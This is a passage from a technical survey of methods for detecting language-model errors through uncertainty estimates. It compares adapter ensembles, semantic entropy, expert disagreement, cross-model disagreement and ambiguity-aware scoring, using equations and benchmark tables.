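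This problem should hurt mutual information more than total entropy, because differences in style between adapters add to the measured disagreement. It should also disappear when the answer is a single letter. On the multiple-choice questions, Gemma's mutual information did come much closer to its total entropy, with AUROCs only 0.003 and 0.019 lower. Some of the disagreement on open-ended questions therefore probably comes from formatting. Manchingal and colleagues did not train a comparison ensemble whose members differed only in their random seeds, so it isn't clear how much the adapters' different training settings contribute.

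### The lowest probability

The score that Manchingal and colleagues propose avoids the problem with capital letters by adding up probabilities over whole answers with the same meaning. Let *P<sub>m</sub>*(*c*) be the total probability that adapter *m* gives to the generated answers with meaning *c*. The score is based on the lowest of these probabilities:

$$u(c) = 1 - \min_m P_m(c)$$

The minimum is low if every adapter is unsure or if just one disagrees. If all five adapters give an answer a probability of 0.6, the uncertainty is 0.4. If four give it 0.7 and one gives it 0.2, the average is still 0.6, but the uncertainty rises to 0.8. The score therefore combines aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

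The same probabilities can also determine whether the model answers a question. It answers only if the lowest probability for one meaning is above the highest probability for every other meaning. The highest probabilities include a margin for answers that the search did not generate. On closed-book TriviaQA, the three models answered between 24% and 46% of the questions, and 95% to 96% of those answers were right. Corrupting the CoQA passages reduced the share of questions they answered from between 31% and 48% to at most 8%.

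For ranking errors, the lowest probability beat the ensemble's total entropy by 0.038 on CoQA and 0.056 on closed-book TriviaQA with Gemma. These gains may come from scoring the meaning of the whole answer, since total entropy is computed only on the first token. On the multiple-choice questions, where both scores use a single token, the lowest probability had no advantage. A fairer control for the open-ended questions would be the adapters' average probability for the same meaning. If the average ranked errors as well as the lowest probability did, the adapters' disagreement would be adding nothing.

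### What fine-tuning does by itself

The adapters had another advantage over semantic entropy, because they were fine-tuned on questions from the same source as the test. Manchingal and colleagues sampled answers for semantic entropy from the original model, without this fine-tuning. They report no results for sampling from a single trained adapter, so any improvement could come from using several parameter settings or from fine-tuning.

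*Small Updates, Big Doubts* measured the effect of fine-tuning by itself. The researchers trained three models on 2,500 questions from each of three sets, then drew ten answers per test question at a temperature of 1.0. In one run with Llama-3.2-3B on closed-book TriviaQA, a single LoRA adapter raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.82 to 0.87. The table gives averages over three random seeds, including results for fine-tuning all parameters.

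| Model | Question set | Unmodified | One LoRA adapter | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | TriviaQA | 0.815 | 0.853 | 0.887 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Natural Questions | 0.701 | 0.741 | 0.775 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SQuAD | 0.715 | 0.805 | 0.780 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | TriviaQA | 0.832 | 0.869 | 0.890 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Natural Questions | 0.767 | 0.772 | 0.820 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SQuAD | 0.667 | 0.753 | 0.809 |
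| Mistral-7B | TriviaQA | 0.787 | 0.879 | 0.842 |
| Mistral-7B | Natural Questions | 0.705 | 0.768 | 0.787 |
| Mistral-7B | SQuAD | 0.683 | 0.744 | 0.765 |

Fine-tuning improved semantic entropy in every case. On TriviaQA, one LoRA adapter raised its AUROC by 0.04 to 0.09, while the Laplace posteriors and the ensemble's total entropy beat semantic entropy by 0.05 to 0.07 in Manchingal and colleagues' closed-book test. Fine-tuning could explain most or all of that difference. The models and training procedures differed, so this comparison shows only that the effect is large enough to matter.

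The gain from fine-tuning also seems to hold at more than one sampling temperature. With Llama-3.2-3B on TriviaQA, single runs with a LoRA adapter improved semantic entropy's score from 0.816 to 0.852 at a temperature of 0.6, and from 0.826 to 0.851 at 0.8, the temperature that Manchingal and colleagues used.

Fine-tuning does not improve every uncertainty score. On TriviaQA, LoRA lowered the AUROC of average token entropy from 0.846 to 0.830 for Llama and from 0.832 to 0.815 for Qwen, but raised it for Mistral. The AUROC of the whole answer's probability rose for all three models, by 0.05 for Llama, 0.08 for Qwen and 0.11 for Mistral. It reached 0.87 to 0.90, close to or above that of semantic entropy, with only one adapter and no repeated sampling.

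This matters for the lowest adapter probability, which is also based on the probability of a whole answer after fine-tuning. Its AUROC on closed-book TriviaQA was 0.833, but a single adapter's probability for the same answer might have scored almost as high. Without that comparison, the result doesn't show that an error detector needs several adapters.

### Why fine-tuning helps

Fine-tuning can make wrong answers easier to detect without making the model better at recognizing the limits of its knowledge. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* reports that accuracy rose by only a few percentage points and attributes most of the gain in detection to more uniform answers. Training a LoRA adapter reduced the mean length of Llama's answers to TriviaQA questions from 7.1 tokens to 4.7, and the standard deviation from 4.3 to 1.6. If answers vary less in form, more of the remaining variation should be in content.

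To find out whether shorter answers were enough, the researchers put examples of short answers in the unmodified Llama model's prompt. On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, its answers became somewhat shorter, but their lengths varied at least as much as before, and semantic entropy got slightly worse. On SQuAD, where the answer appears in the passage, the examples made the lengths vary less, and semantic entropy improved from 0.715 to 0.767.

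These results fit the explanation, but length is a crude measure of uniformity. The standard deviation includes differences between questions across the whole test set, whereas semantic entropy depends only on differences between answers to the same question. Fine-tuning could also have changed which answers were wrong or how the model distributed its probability among them. A more direct test would measure how often samples with the same meaning end up in different groups before and after training.

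The researchers also trained classifiers to predict errors from the models' internal representations. If fine-tuning had made information about errors clearer in those representations, the classifiers should have improved too. With LoRA, they improved on TriviaQA but got worse on Natural Questions for all three models. This supports the view that fine-tuning mainly changes how uncertainty appears in the output.

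A change in output style can also affect the grading. Manchingal and colleagues marked CoQA answers against a single reference answer, accepting answers that partly matched its wording. They examined 40 questions where the adapters treated two answers as equivalent but the marking rule accepted only one. In 31 of these, the rule rejected a suitable answer, such as "Five" for "5". Marking a confident answer wrong only because of its wording lowers the AUROC of any good uncertainty score. This kind of mistake probably affects the unmodified model more, because adapters trained on CoQA learn to imitate the style of its reference answers.

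The cleanest comparison would use one fine-tuned adapter to produce a fixed answer to each question, then test how well three measures predict which of those answers are wrong: the semantic entropy of the adapter's samples, the entropy of a posterior around the adapter, and the adapter's disagreement with other adapters.

### Experts inside one model

Mixture-of-experts language models already contain many small networks that an experimenter might treat as an ensemble. Each layer has a set of these networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. The layer adds their outputs, weighted by the router's probabilities. Comparing the experts would measure disagreement without extra training or repeated passes.

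Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026) tested this idea in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*. They used OLMoE-1B-7B, which has 64 experts per layer, and Gemma-4-26B, which has 128 and one that all tokens share. Each model selects eight experts per token. If expert *i* has output *e<sub>i</sub>* and router probability *g<sub>i</sub>*, their measure of agreement is

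$$\sum_i \sum_j g_i\, g_j \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

where the cosine is 1 for outputs that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. Low similarity is supposed to indicate epistemic uncertainty, as disagreement does in an ordinary ensemble.

Averaged over five question sets, the similarity score had an AUROC of 0.40 for OLMoE's answers, much worse than the 0.77 for semantic entropy from five samples at a temperature of 0.7. For Gemma's answers, the similarity score was better than semantic entropy, with an AUROC of 0.72 compared with 0.58. When Fonseca and colleagues used expert disagreement to identify individual hallucinated tokens, its AUROC was 0.44 on both models, which is below chance.

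The inconsistency isn't surprising, because experts are trained to divide up the work rather than to be alternative versions of the same model. Their outputs can differ because each contributes something the others don't. The similarity score also depends on the router's weights, not only on how much the experts agree. If two experts produce unrelated outputs, the score is 0.50 with weights of 0.5 each but 0.82 with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, because the formula counts each expert's perfect agreement with itself.

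Fonseca and colleagues got much better results by training a classifier on many internal signals, including expert similarity, router behaviour, attention and hidden states. The classifier averaged AUROCs of 0.88 on OLMoE and 0.91 on Gemma. But HaluNet, a trained detector that uses no information about experts, reached 0.85 and 0.90. Most of the advantage over sampling may therefore come from training on labelled errors, and expert disagreement probably contributes little.

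### Disagreement between separate models

Separate language models can differ more than adapters on one shared model, and comparing them requires only their answers. Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) add this comparison to repeated sampling in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*. According to Manchingal and colleagues, the method compares how similar answers from different models are with how similar answers from the same model are.

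A simplified version shows what this difference measures. Suppose two models give answer *a* with probabilities *p<sub>a</sub>* and *q<sub>a</sub>*, and two answers have a similarity of 1 if they mean the same thing and 0 otherwise. Two samples from the first model then agree with probability ∑*p<sub>a</sub>*², two from the second agree with probability ∑*q<sub>a</sub>*², and one sample from each agrees with probability ∑*p<sub>a</sub>q<sub>a</sub>*. The average similarity within the models minus the similarity between them is

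$$\frac{1}{2}\Big(\sum_a p_a^2 + \sum_a q_a^2\Big) - \sum_a p_a q_a = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a (p_a - q_a)^2$$

This is twice the variance of each answer's probability across the two models, summed over the answers. It is therefore the same kind of epistemic measure as the one in the variance decomposition, but it can be computed without access to either model's parameters.

The difference reaches its maximum of 1 when each model is certain of a different answer. It is zero when both models split their answers the same way. Only repeated sampling reveals the uncertainty in that case, which is a good reason to combine the two measures.

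The comparison can't reveal an error that both models share. As with Park and colleagues' draft models, the models can also disagree because a less capable one lacks the relevant knowledge, even when the answer being tested is right.

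## When does each measure give the wrong signal?

An uncertainty score can be high for a right answer, a false alarm that may lead someone to reject it, or low for a wrong answer, which may lead someone to accept it. In theory, parameter perturbation should raise fewer false alarms than sampling. Suppose we ask a model to name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War, and it knows both and gives each a probability of 0.5. Its samples disagree, with an entropy of 0.69 nats, although every one of them is right. If all plausible parameter settings produce the same even split, the mutual information between the answer and the parameters is zero, as it should be for a model that knows the answer.

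### Questions with several right answers

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) measured how much such questions harm existing uncertainty scores in *Why Don't You Know?*. They took real search questions with lists of valid answers and had GPT-5 draft three versions of each. One version adds a clue that only one answer fits. Another asks for any one of the valid answers, like the question about the Civil War. The third leaves out a key detail, so nobody can answer it properly without asking what it means. Human annotators checked and corrected the drafts, which left 539 sets of three.

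They applied 16 scores to answers from five models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and GPT-4.1. They evaluated each score by its prediction–rejection ratio (PRR), which measures how the quality of the remaining answers changes as the most uncertain ones are discarded. The PRR is 0 if discarding by the score works no better than discarding at random, and 1 if it works as well as discarding all the wrong answers first. The table gives averages over the five models.

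| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, plus ambiguous questions | All three versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.587 | 0.425 | 0.439 | 0.426 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

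All 16 scores did worse when a question had several right answers. Grouping samples by meaning doesn't prevent this, because the right answers differ in meaning. If a model assigns equal probability to ten right answers, each has a probability of 0.1 and a negative log probability of 2.30. A model guessing at random among ten wrong answers gets the same score.

Semantic density, which combines token probabilities with similarity of meaning, did best on questions with one right answer but worse than semantic entropy on other questions. The performance of stated confidence dropped the most on average, though it remained competitive for GPT-4.1.

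Some of the drop may have another cause, since the single-answer version contains an extra clue and therefore tests slightly different knowledge. More importantly, none of the 16 scores involves changing a model's parameters, so the study shows room for a better score on these questions but not that an epistemic score would be better.

Perturbation can also raise false alarms when a question has more than one correct answer. Suppose either side in the English Civil War is a correct answer, and one parameter setting always names the Royalists while another always names the Parliamentarians. The mutual information is 0.69 nats, the highest possible for two answers, even though both settings are right. Disagreement between parameter settings proves an error only if at most one of their answers can be correct.

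A theoretical result also counts against both kinds of score. According to *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026), Tomov and colleagues (2025) proved that scores based on consistency among samples or on ensembles are guaranteed to correlate with epistemic uncertainty only when aleatoric uncertainty is zero. Tomov and colleagues also found that these scores fell to near chance on ambiguous questions.

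Entropy can give the wrong order when two models are compared by epistemic uncertainty, measured here as reducible loss, the divergence of a model's prediction from the true distribution. Suppose one model gives two possible answers probabilities of 0.5 each, and another gives them 0.95 and 0.05. Their entropies are 0.69 and 0.20. If only the first answer is right, their reducible losses are 0.69 and 0.05, so the second model is less uncertain by both measures. If both answers are right, each with a true probability of 0.5, the entropies are unchanged but the reducible losses become zero and 0.83. The second model then has the higher epistemic uncertainty despite its lower entropy.

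Semantic entropy's PRR of 0.43 is well above chance, so Goloburda's results are less discouraging than those of Tomov and colleagues. This may be partly because the two studies test the scores against different targets. Goloburda and colleagues accept any valid answer, so a model that always names the Royalists makes no error, even if it never learned that the other faction existed, but its reducible loss could still be large.

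### Asking again with an answer in the prompt

Yadkori and colleagues (2024) proposed a score that is meant to ignore harmless variation and doesn't require changing the parameters. It uses iterative prompting, in which the model answers the question and the experimenter then adds that answer to the prompt and asks again, possibly several times. According to Staliūnaitė and colleagues, the method assumes that predictions are insensitive to the earlier answers when the uncertainty is aleatoric. If the model has learned about both factions, its prediction should not change when the prompt mentions one of them, but a model that has not learned about them may follow whatever the prompt contains.

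With two rounds, the score is the mutual information between the first answer *Y*<sub>1</sub> and the second answer *Y*<sub>2</sub>:

$$I(Y_1; Y_2) = \sum_{y_1, y_2} p(y_1, y_2) \log \frac{p(y_1, y_2)}{p(y_1)\,p(y_2)}$$

Suppose a model splits its first answer evenly between two options. If its second answer is also evenly split, regardless of the first, the score is zero. If the model instead repeats its first answer, which is now in the prompt, 90% of the time, the score is 0.37 nats.

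There is a connection to the posterior over parameters. An ideal Bayesian learner that treated the first answer as another draw from the true source would use it to learn about θ. The two answers would then depend on each other only through θ, which implies

$$I(Y_1; Y_2) \le I(Y; \theta)$$

The score would be a lower bound on the mutual information that perturbation methods are meant to estimate, but a language model does not necessarily treat text in its prompt this way. A model that has learned about both factions might respond to the mention of one by naming the other. If it always did this, the score would be 0.69, the maximum, even though the model has all the relevant information. A model that gives the same answer regardless of the prompt scores zero whether that answer is right or wrong.

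Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested the score and five others on AmbigQA, a set of search questions, more than half of them ambiguous, and on TriviaQA, where most questions have one right answer. For each score, they trained a small network to predict whether the model's answer was wrong. They also tried adding whether the question was ambiguous as an input, taken either from labels or from a classifier. The table gives PRRs for three of the scores on Qwen3-14B. "Highest probability" is one minus the probability of the most likely sampled answer.

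| Score | AmbigQA, score alone | AmbigQA, labels | AmbigQA, classifier | TriviaQA, score alone | TriviaQA, labels | TriviaQA, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.483 | 0.504 | 0.512 | 0.738 | 0.738 | 0.758 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.471 | 0.513 | 0.641 | 0.673 | 0.759 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.014 | 0.058 | 0.078 | 0.204 | 0.196 | 0.568 |

On AmbigQA, where iterative prompting should have an advantage, its score alone was no better than discarding answers at random. The score also did much worse than the others on TriviaQA, so ambiguity can't be the main reason it failed. These results are stronger evidence against using the score to detect errors in practice than against the idea behind it, because the score depends on how a model responds to seeing an answer in its prompt, which may have little to do with the model's knowledge.

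### Separating ambiguity from ignorance

Another remedy is to detect ambiguity separately, as the labels and the classifier in that experiment do, and adjust for it instead of looking for a score that ignores it. Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained one small network to interpret the score on ambiguous questions and another for the rest. In their data, high semantic entropy strongly indicated error on unambiguous questions but only weakly on ambiguous ones.

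The labels improved semantic entropy's score by 0.05 on AmbigQA and 0.03 on TriviaQA. The classifier's predictions helped more. For iterative prompting on TriviaQA, the labels gave no improvement, while the classifier raised the PRR from 0.204 to 0.568. The paper attributes the classifier's advantage to the extra detail in a continuous probability, but that seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. The classifier's output probably also contains information about errors that is unrelated to ambiguity.

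A third question set shows how much the number of right answers can matter. It consists of yes-or-no questions, and the marking accepts either answer when the evidence conflicts, as it does for 82 of the 100 test questions. Qwen3-14B made 8 errors, all on the other 18. Semantic entropy had a PRR of 0.086 by itself and 0.968 with the labels. This is an extreme case, since the model could not be wrong on most of the questions.

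In practice nobody has such labels, and detecting ambiguity is hard. One approach is to generate several clarifications *c* of a question *x*, have the model answer each clarified version, and calculate

$$H(Y \mid x) - \mathbb{E}_{c}\big[H(Y \mid x, c)\big]$$

This is the same entropy decomposition, with clarifications instead of parameter settings. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, argue that a model's ignorance distorts the result. For example, the question "When did the series The Office end?" could refer to the British or the American series. If a model knows only one of the dates and gives it for both series, the answers agree and the measurement shows no ambiguity. The measurement can also show ambiguity where there is none, if two clarifications mean the same thing but their wording leads the model to different answers.

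Nahum and colleagues therefore leave out the answers. A language model writes clarifications, and the method groups those with the same meaning and measures ambiguity as the entropy of the groups. Averaged over three benchmarks, this detected ambiguous inputs with an AUROC of 0.633, compared with 0.609 for methods that use answers, and it used at most a quarter as many output tokens. Neither figure is high, and the classifier that Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained did somewhat better on AmbigQA, at 0.69 to 0.73 depending on the model, but only about 0.62 on TriviaQA. Nahum and colleagues also set aside clear questions with several right answers, such as the one about the Civil War, so their method would not help with those.

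### Confident errors

Ambiguous questions can also make a model look too certain. When Goloburda and colleagues removed a key detail from a question, the models almost never asked for it. They chose one interpretation and answered consistently, and most uncertainty scores were lower for these answers than for ordinary wrong answers. Goloburda's team counted every such answer as an error, but it would count as correct under AmbigQA's marking if it fitted any reasonable interpretation.

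Other confident errors don't depend on the marking. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) tested both whether models had the relevant knowledge and how certain they were. It found that models can hallucinate with high certainty even when they have the correct knowledge. This was consistent across models and datasets. These errors were distinctive enough to single out, and they were hard to reduce with existing methods.

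The adapter experiments by Manchingal and colleagues roughly indicate how often comparing several models fails to expose a confident error. Under their strict rule for answering, all five adapters strongly favoured the same wrong answer on about 1% to 2% of the closed-book TriviaQA questions. Some of these answers may have been marked wrong by mistake, and a looser rule would let more errors through. The experiments also didn't test whether the models had the correct knowledge.

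The usual case for perturbation is that wrong answers come from gaps in what a model learned. The errors that Simhi and colleagues describe don't fit this case, because if the model has the knowledge, there is no gap in the ordinary sense. Perturbation could still work if a small change in the parameters would bring out the right answer. Li and colleagues found that stability helped most on hard-to-detect hallucinations, which suggests that some confident errors would change this easily. But if every plausible parameter setting gives the same wrong answer, perturbation and sampling will both miss it.

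An improvement in AUROC can't show whether the noise that Liu and colleagues inject reduces confident errors, because the improvement can come entirely from reordering questions on which the samples already disagreed. Testing this would require counting the wrong answers on which all samples agree, with and without noise, as well as the right answers on which the noise makes the samples disagree.

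### Errors that every model shares

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues divide a model's reducible loss into a "visible" part, which disagreement within an ensemble can reveal, and an "invisible" part, which it can't.

To measure them, they combine the predictions of *S* models into a geometric pool. This means averaging the log probabilities of each token and then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. Let *L̄* be the models' average loss, *L*(*q̄*) the loss of the pool, and *E* the irreducible loss. Then

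$$\bar L - E = \underbrace{\bar L - L(\bar q)}_{\text{visible}} + \underbrace{L(\bar q) - E}_{\text{invisible}}$$

The visible part, called the spread, is the amount by which pooling reduces the loss. It equals the average divergence from the pool to its members, so it is zero if all the models agree. It can be computed from the predictions without knowing the right answer.

Suppose a yes-or-no question has one right answer, so *E* is zero, and two models give that answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The geometric mean of the models' probabilities is 0.3 for each answer, so after rescaling the pool gives each answer 0.5. The models' losses are 0.11 and 2.30, which average 1.20. Subtracting the pool's loss of 0.69 leaves a spread of 0.51. The table compares this with two cases in which the models agree.

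| Probability of the right answer in the two models | Average loss | Visible | Invisible | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.20 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 2.30 | 0 | 2.30 | 0.33 |

In the second row, both models have the same epistemic uncertainty. The spread between them is zero, but samples from either one will vary, so the uncertainty shows up in the entropy. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues make the same point about the usual entropy decomposition, whose "aleatoric" term, the average entropy of the models, also includes any epistemic uncertainty that all the models share. The last row shows a confident error that both models share. Its loss is the largest of the three, but the spread is zero and the entropy is low.

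Models can share errors because they learned from the same text or because their architecture is too small to represent the true distribution. A Bayesian posterior over the parameters of one architecture can't reveal errors caused by the architecture's size, since every parameter setting has the same limitation.

### How much disagreement reveals

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the spread in several families of open-weight models on recent web text. In the Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi families, the members of an ensemble came from training runs that differed only in the random seed. For Qwen, they paired Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models of similar size.

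Both parts of the reducible loss shrink as models grow, but at different rates. They fitted each part with a power law in the number of parameters *N*:

$$\text{visible} \propto N^{-\gamma}, \qquad \text{invisible} \propto N^{-\alpha}$$

In the open-weight families, γ was between 0.12 and 0.20 and α was between 0.24 and 0.33. Making a model ten times larger therefore reduces the visible part by about 24% to 37% and the invisible part by about 43% to 53%. Larger models disagree less, but the disagreement makes up a growing share of what they still have to learn. The last column of the table gives the paper's projected shares for models with a trillion parameters, and the other two columns apply the same fitted laws to smaller sizes.

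| Family | 1 billion parameters | 10 billion | 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 12% | 14% | 19% |
| DataDecide, C4 data | 11% | 12% | 17% |
| DataDecide, Dolma data | 10% | 13% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 | 14% | 20% | 33% |
| Delphi | 10% | 12% | 20% |

At the model sizes used in the hallucination experiments, disagreement between even separately trained models would therefore reveal only about a tenth to a fifth of their reducible loss. Qwen's share may be larger because its two generations differ more from each other.

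These percentages depend on the irreducible loss, which nobody knows. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate it at 0.317 nats per byte of text, and it can't be much higher because the best model they tested reached 0.334. Their fit also allows lower values, which could reduce the trillion-parameter share for Qwen to as little as 17%. If the irreducible loss were below roughly 0.14 to 0.20, depending on the model family, the visible share would shrink rather than grow as models get larger.

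More training data doesn't seem to reduce disagreement much. In small character-level models, the spread changed little once training had passed about 25 bytes of text per parameter. This counts against Liu and colleagues' argument for using small noise, which is that enormous training sets leave only a narrow posterior.

### Ranking contexts by entropy and by disagreement

A disagreement score could still detect reducible loss very well while capturing only a tenth of it, as long as the score is highest where the loss is highest. For example, a score equal to a tenth of the reducible loss in every context would rank all contexts perfectly.

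Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this on individual next-token predictions. They couldn't measure the true reducible loss at each position, so they estimated it as the average divergence of the smaller models' predictions from those of a stronger reference model. They fitted one straight line to predict this estimate from the ensemble's spread, and another to predict it from the entropy of a single model. The table gives *R*², the proportion of the variation that each line explained on new text, for the largest models they tested in each family.

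| Models tested | Reference | Spread | Entropy of one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 410 million | MPT-30B | 0.351 | 0.265 |
| DataDecide, 598 million | OLMo-7B | 0.273 | 0.127 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.536 | 0.096 |
| Delphi, 9.7 billion | Delphi 25B | 0.347 | 0.116 |

Spread did better than entropy in all four families, which is the best evidence so far that disagreement between models can track missing knowledge more closely than one model's uncertainty does. The result also fits the false alarms on questions with several right answers. Ordinary text can usually continue in many acceptable ways, so much of a model's next-token entropy is aleatoric. Entropy's disadvantage should be smaller on factual questions with one right answer, especially when samples are grouped by meaning.

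In the character-level models, entropy did better than spread at every size tested, up to about 50 million parameters.

The choice of reference may also favour spread. If the reference shares an error with the smaller models, the divergence between them is small and the test doesn't count the error. The test therefore leaves out some of the errors that an ensemble can't reveal. Spread's lead was largest for Qwen and Delphi, whose references came from the same family, and smallest for Pythia, whose reference was an unrelated model. Size could also explain this pattern, since the Qwen and Delphi models were much larger.

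*R*² measures how well a score predicts the size of the loss, so a score with a curved relationship to the loss could have a low *R*² and still rank contexts well.

### Models with a common history

The ensembles in that study came from separate training runs, which most people who want to check a language model's answers can't afford. Cheaper methods start from one trained model. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured what is lost this way by training small character-level models of up to 170 million parameters. They copied a partly trained model, continued training the copy on the remaining data in a different order, and compared it with the original at the end.

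The later the copies separated, the less they disagreed. If *b* is the amount of training before the split and *T* is the total, the proportion of the spread that disappeared was approximately

$$0.857 \left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445}$$

Splitting the copies halfway through training loses about 63% of the spread, and splitting them with a tenth of the training left loses about 82%. Copies that split later also ended training with more similar parameters. Each copy starts with whatever the original had already learned, including its mistakes, and later training on the same data does little to make them differ.

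Pairs of LoRA adapters trained on a model that had completed 62.5% of its training disagreed even less than copies that split at the same point and continued to train all their parameters. Each adapter pair had 9% to 18% of the spread of two independent models, compared with 25% to 38% for the copies. Raising the adapters' rank didn't close the gap.

If the proportions carried over to larger models, disagreement between two adapters would reveal perhaps 1% to 4% of the reducible loss. This estimate is rough because it combines results from different models, and because the adapters in this experiment continued general training instead of learning to answer questions. The adapters also predicted text worse than the fully trained copies did, so their agreement did not mean they had less left to learn.

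Rewarding copies for disagreeing with the original model can restore some of the lost diversity, but it can also make their predictions worse. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues added such a reward, the spread increased by a factor of 2.3 to 2.7, but the worse predictions cancelled 93% to 106% of the extra benefit from pooling. Similarly, an experimenter can get any amount of disagreement by injecting enough noise, but the extra disagreement may come from damage to the model and be a poor measure of what the model failed to learn.

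The ensembles also disagreed more, sometimes several times more, on specialised material such as chess games, chemical formulas and formal proofs than on ordinary web pages. This is consistent with the earlier finding that disagreement among adapters detected corrupted passages better than it detected errors.

### Looking beyond the parameters

If all the models in an ensemble make the same mistake, changing the parameters may be the wrong way to look for it. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) defines epistemic uncertainty more broadly, as uncertainty that some experiment could reduce. The experiment could be trying different parameters, asking the user a question, retrieving a document or changing the prompt.

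On this view, whether uncertainty is epistemic depends on what someone can find out. A coin toss is random to someone watching it, but much less so to someone who can measure the coin's exact motion. Uncertainty about an ambiguous question is also reducible, and therefore epistemic, if the user can explain which series called *The Office* they meant. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues therefore object to earlier work that called this uncertainty aleatoric while recommending that the model ask for clarification.

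They measure the uncertainty that extra context *C* would remove as

$$H\big[P(Y \mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{c}\big[H[P(Y \mid x, c)]\big]$$

The definition can cover an error that all parameter settings share. If every perturbed version of a model says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, perturbation shows no uncertainty, even though reading an encyclopedia page might change the model's answer.

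Whether the formula detects such an error depends on how its first term is calculated. Suppose the model is certain of Sydney without context, and two pieces of context are equally likely: an encyclopedia page, which makes it certain of Canberra, and an irrelevant page, which leaves it certain of Sydney. Calculating the first term from the model's answer without context makes both that term and the result zero, while calculating it from the average of the two answers with context makes both 0.69 nats. The two calculations would agree if the model's answer without context were the average of its answers with context, but a language model needn't satisfy that condition, and a confidently wrong one doesn't.

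The version based on the average can therefore reveal a confident error, but the experimenter has to choose which contexts to include and what probability to assign to each. This choice has much the same role as the size of the noise in parameter perturbation. A page with a false claim could also change the model's answer from right to wrong, and the score would then be high even though the original answer was correct.
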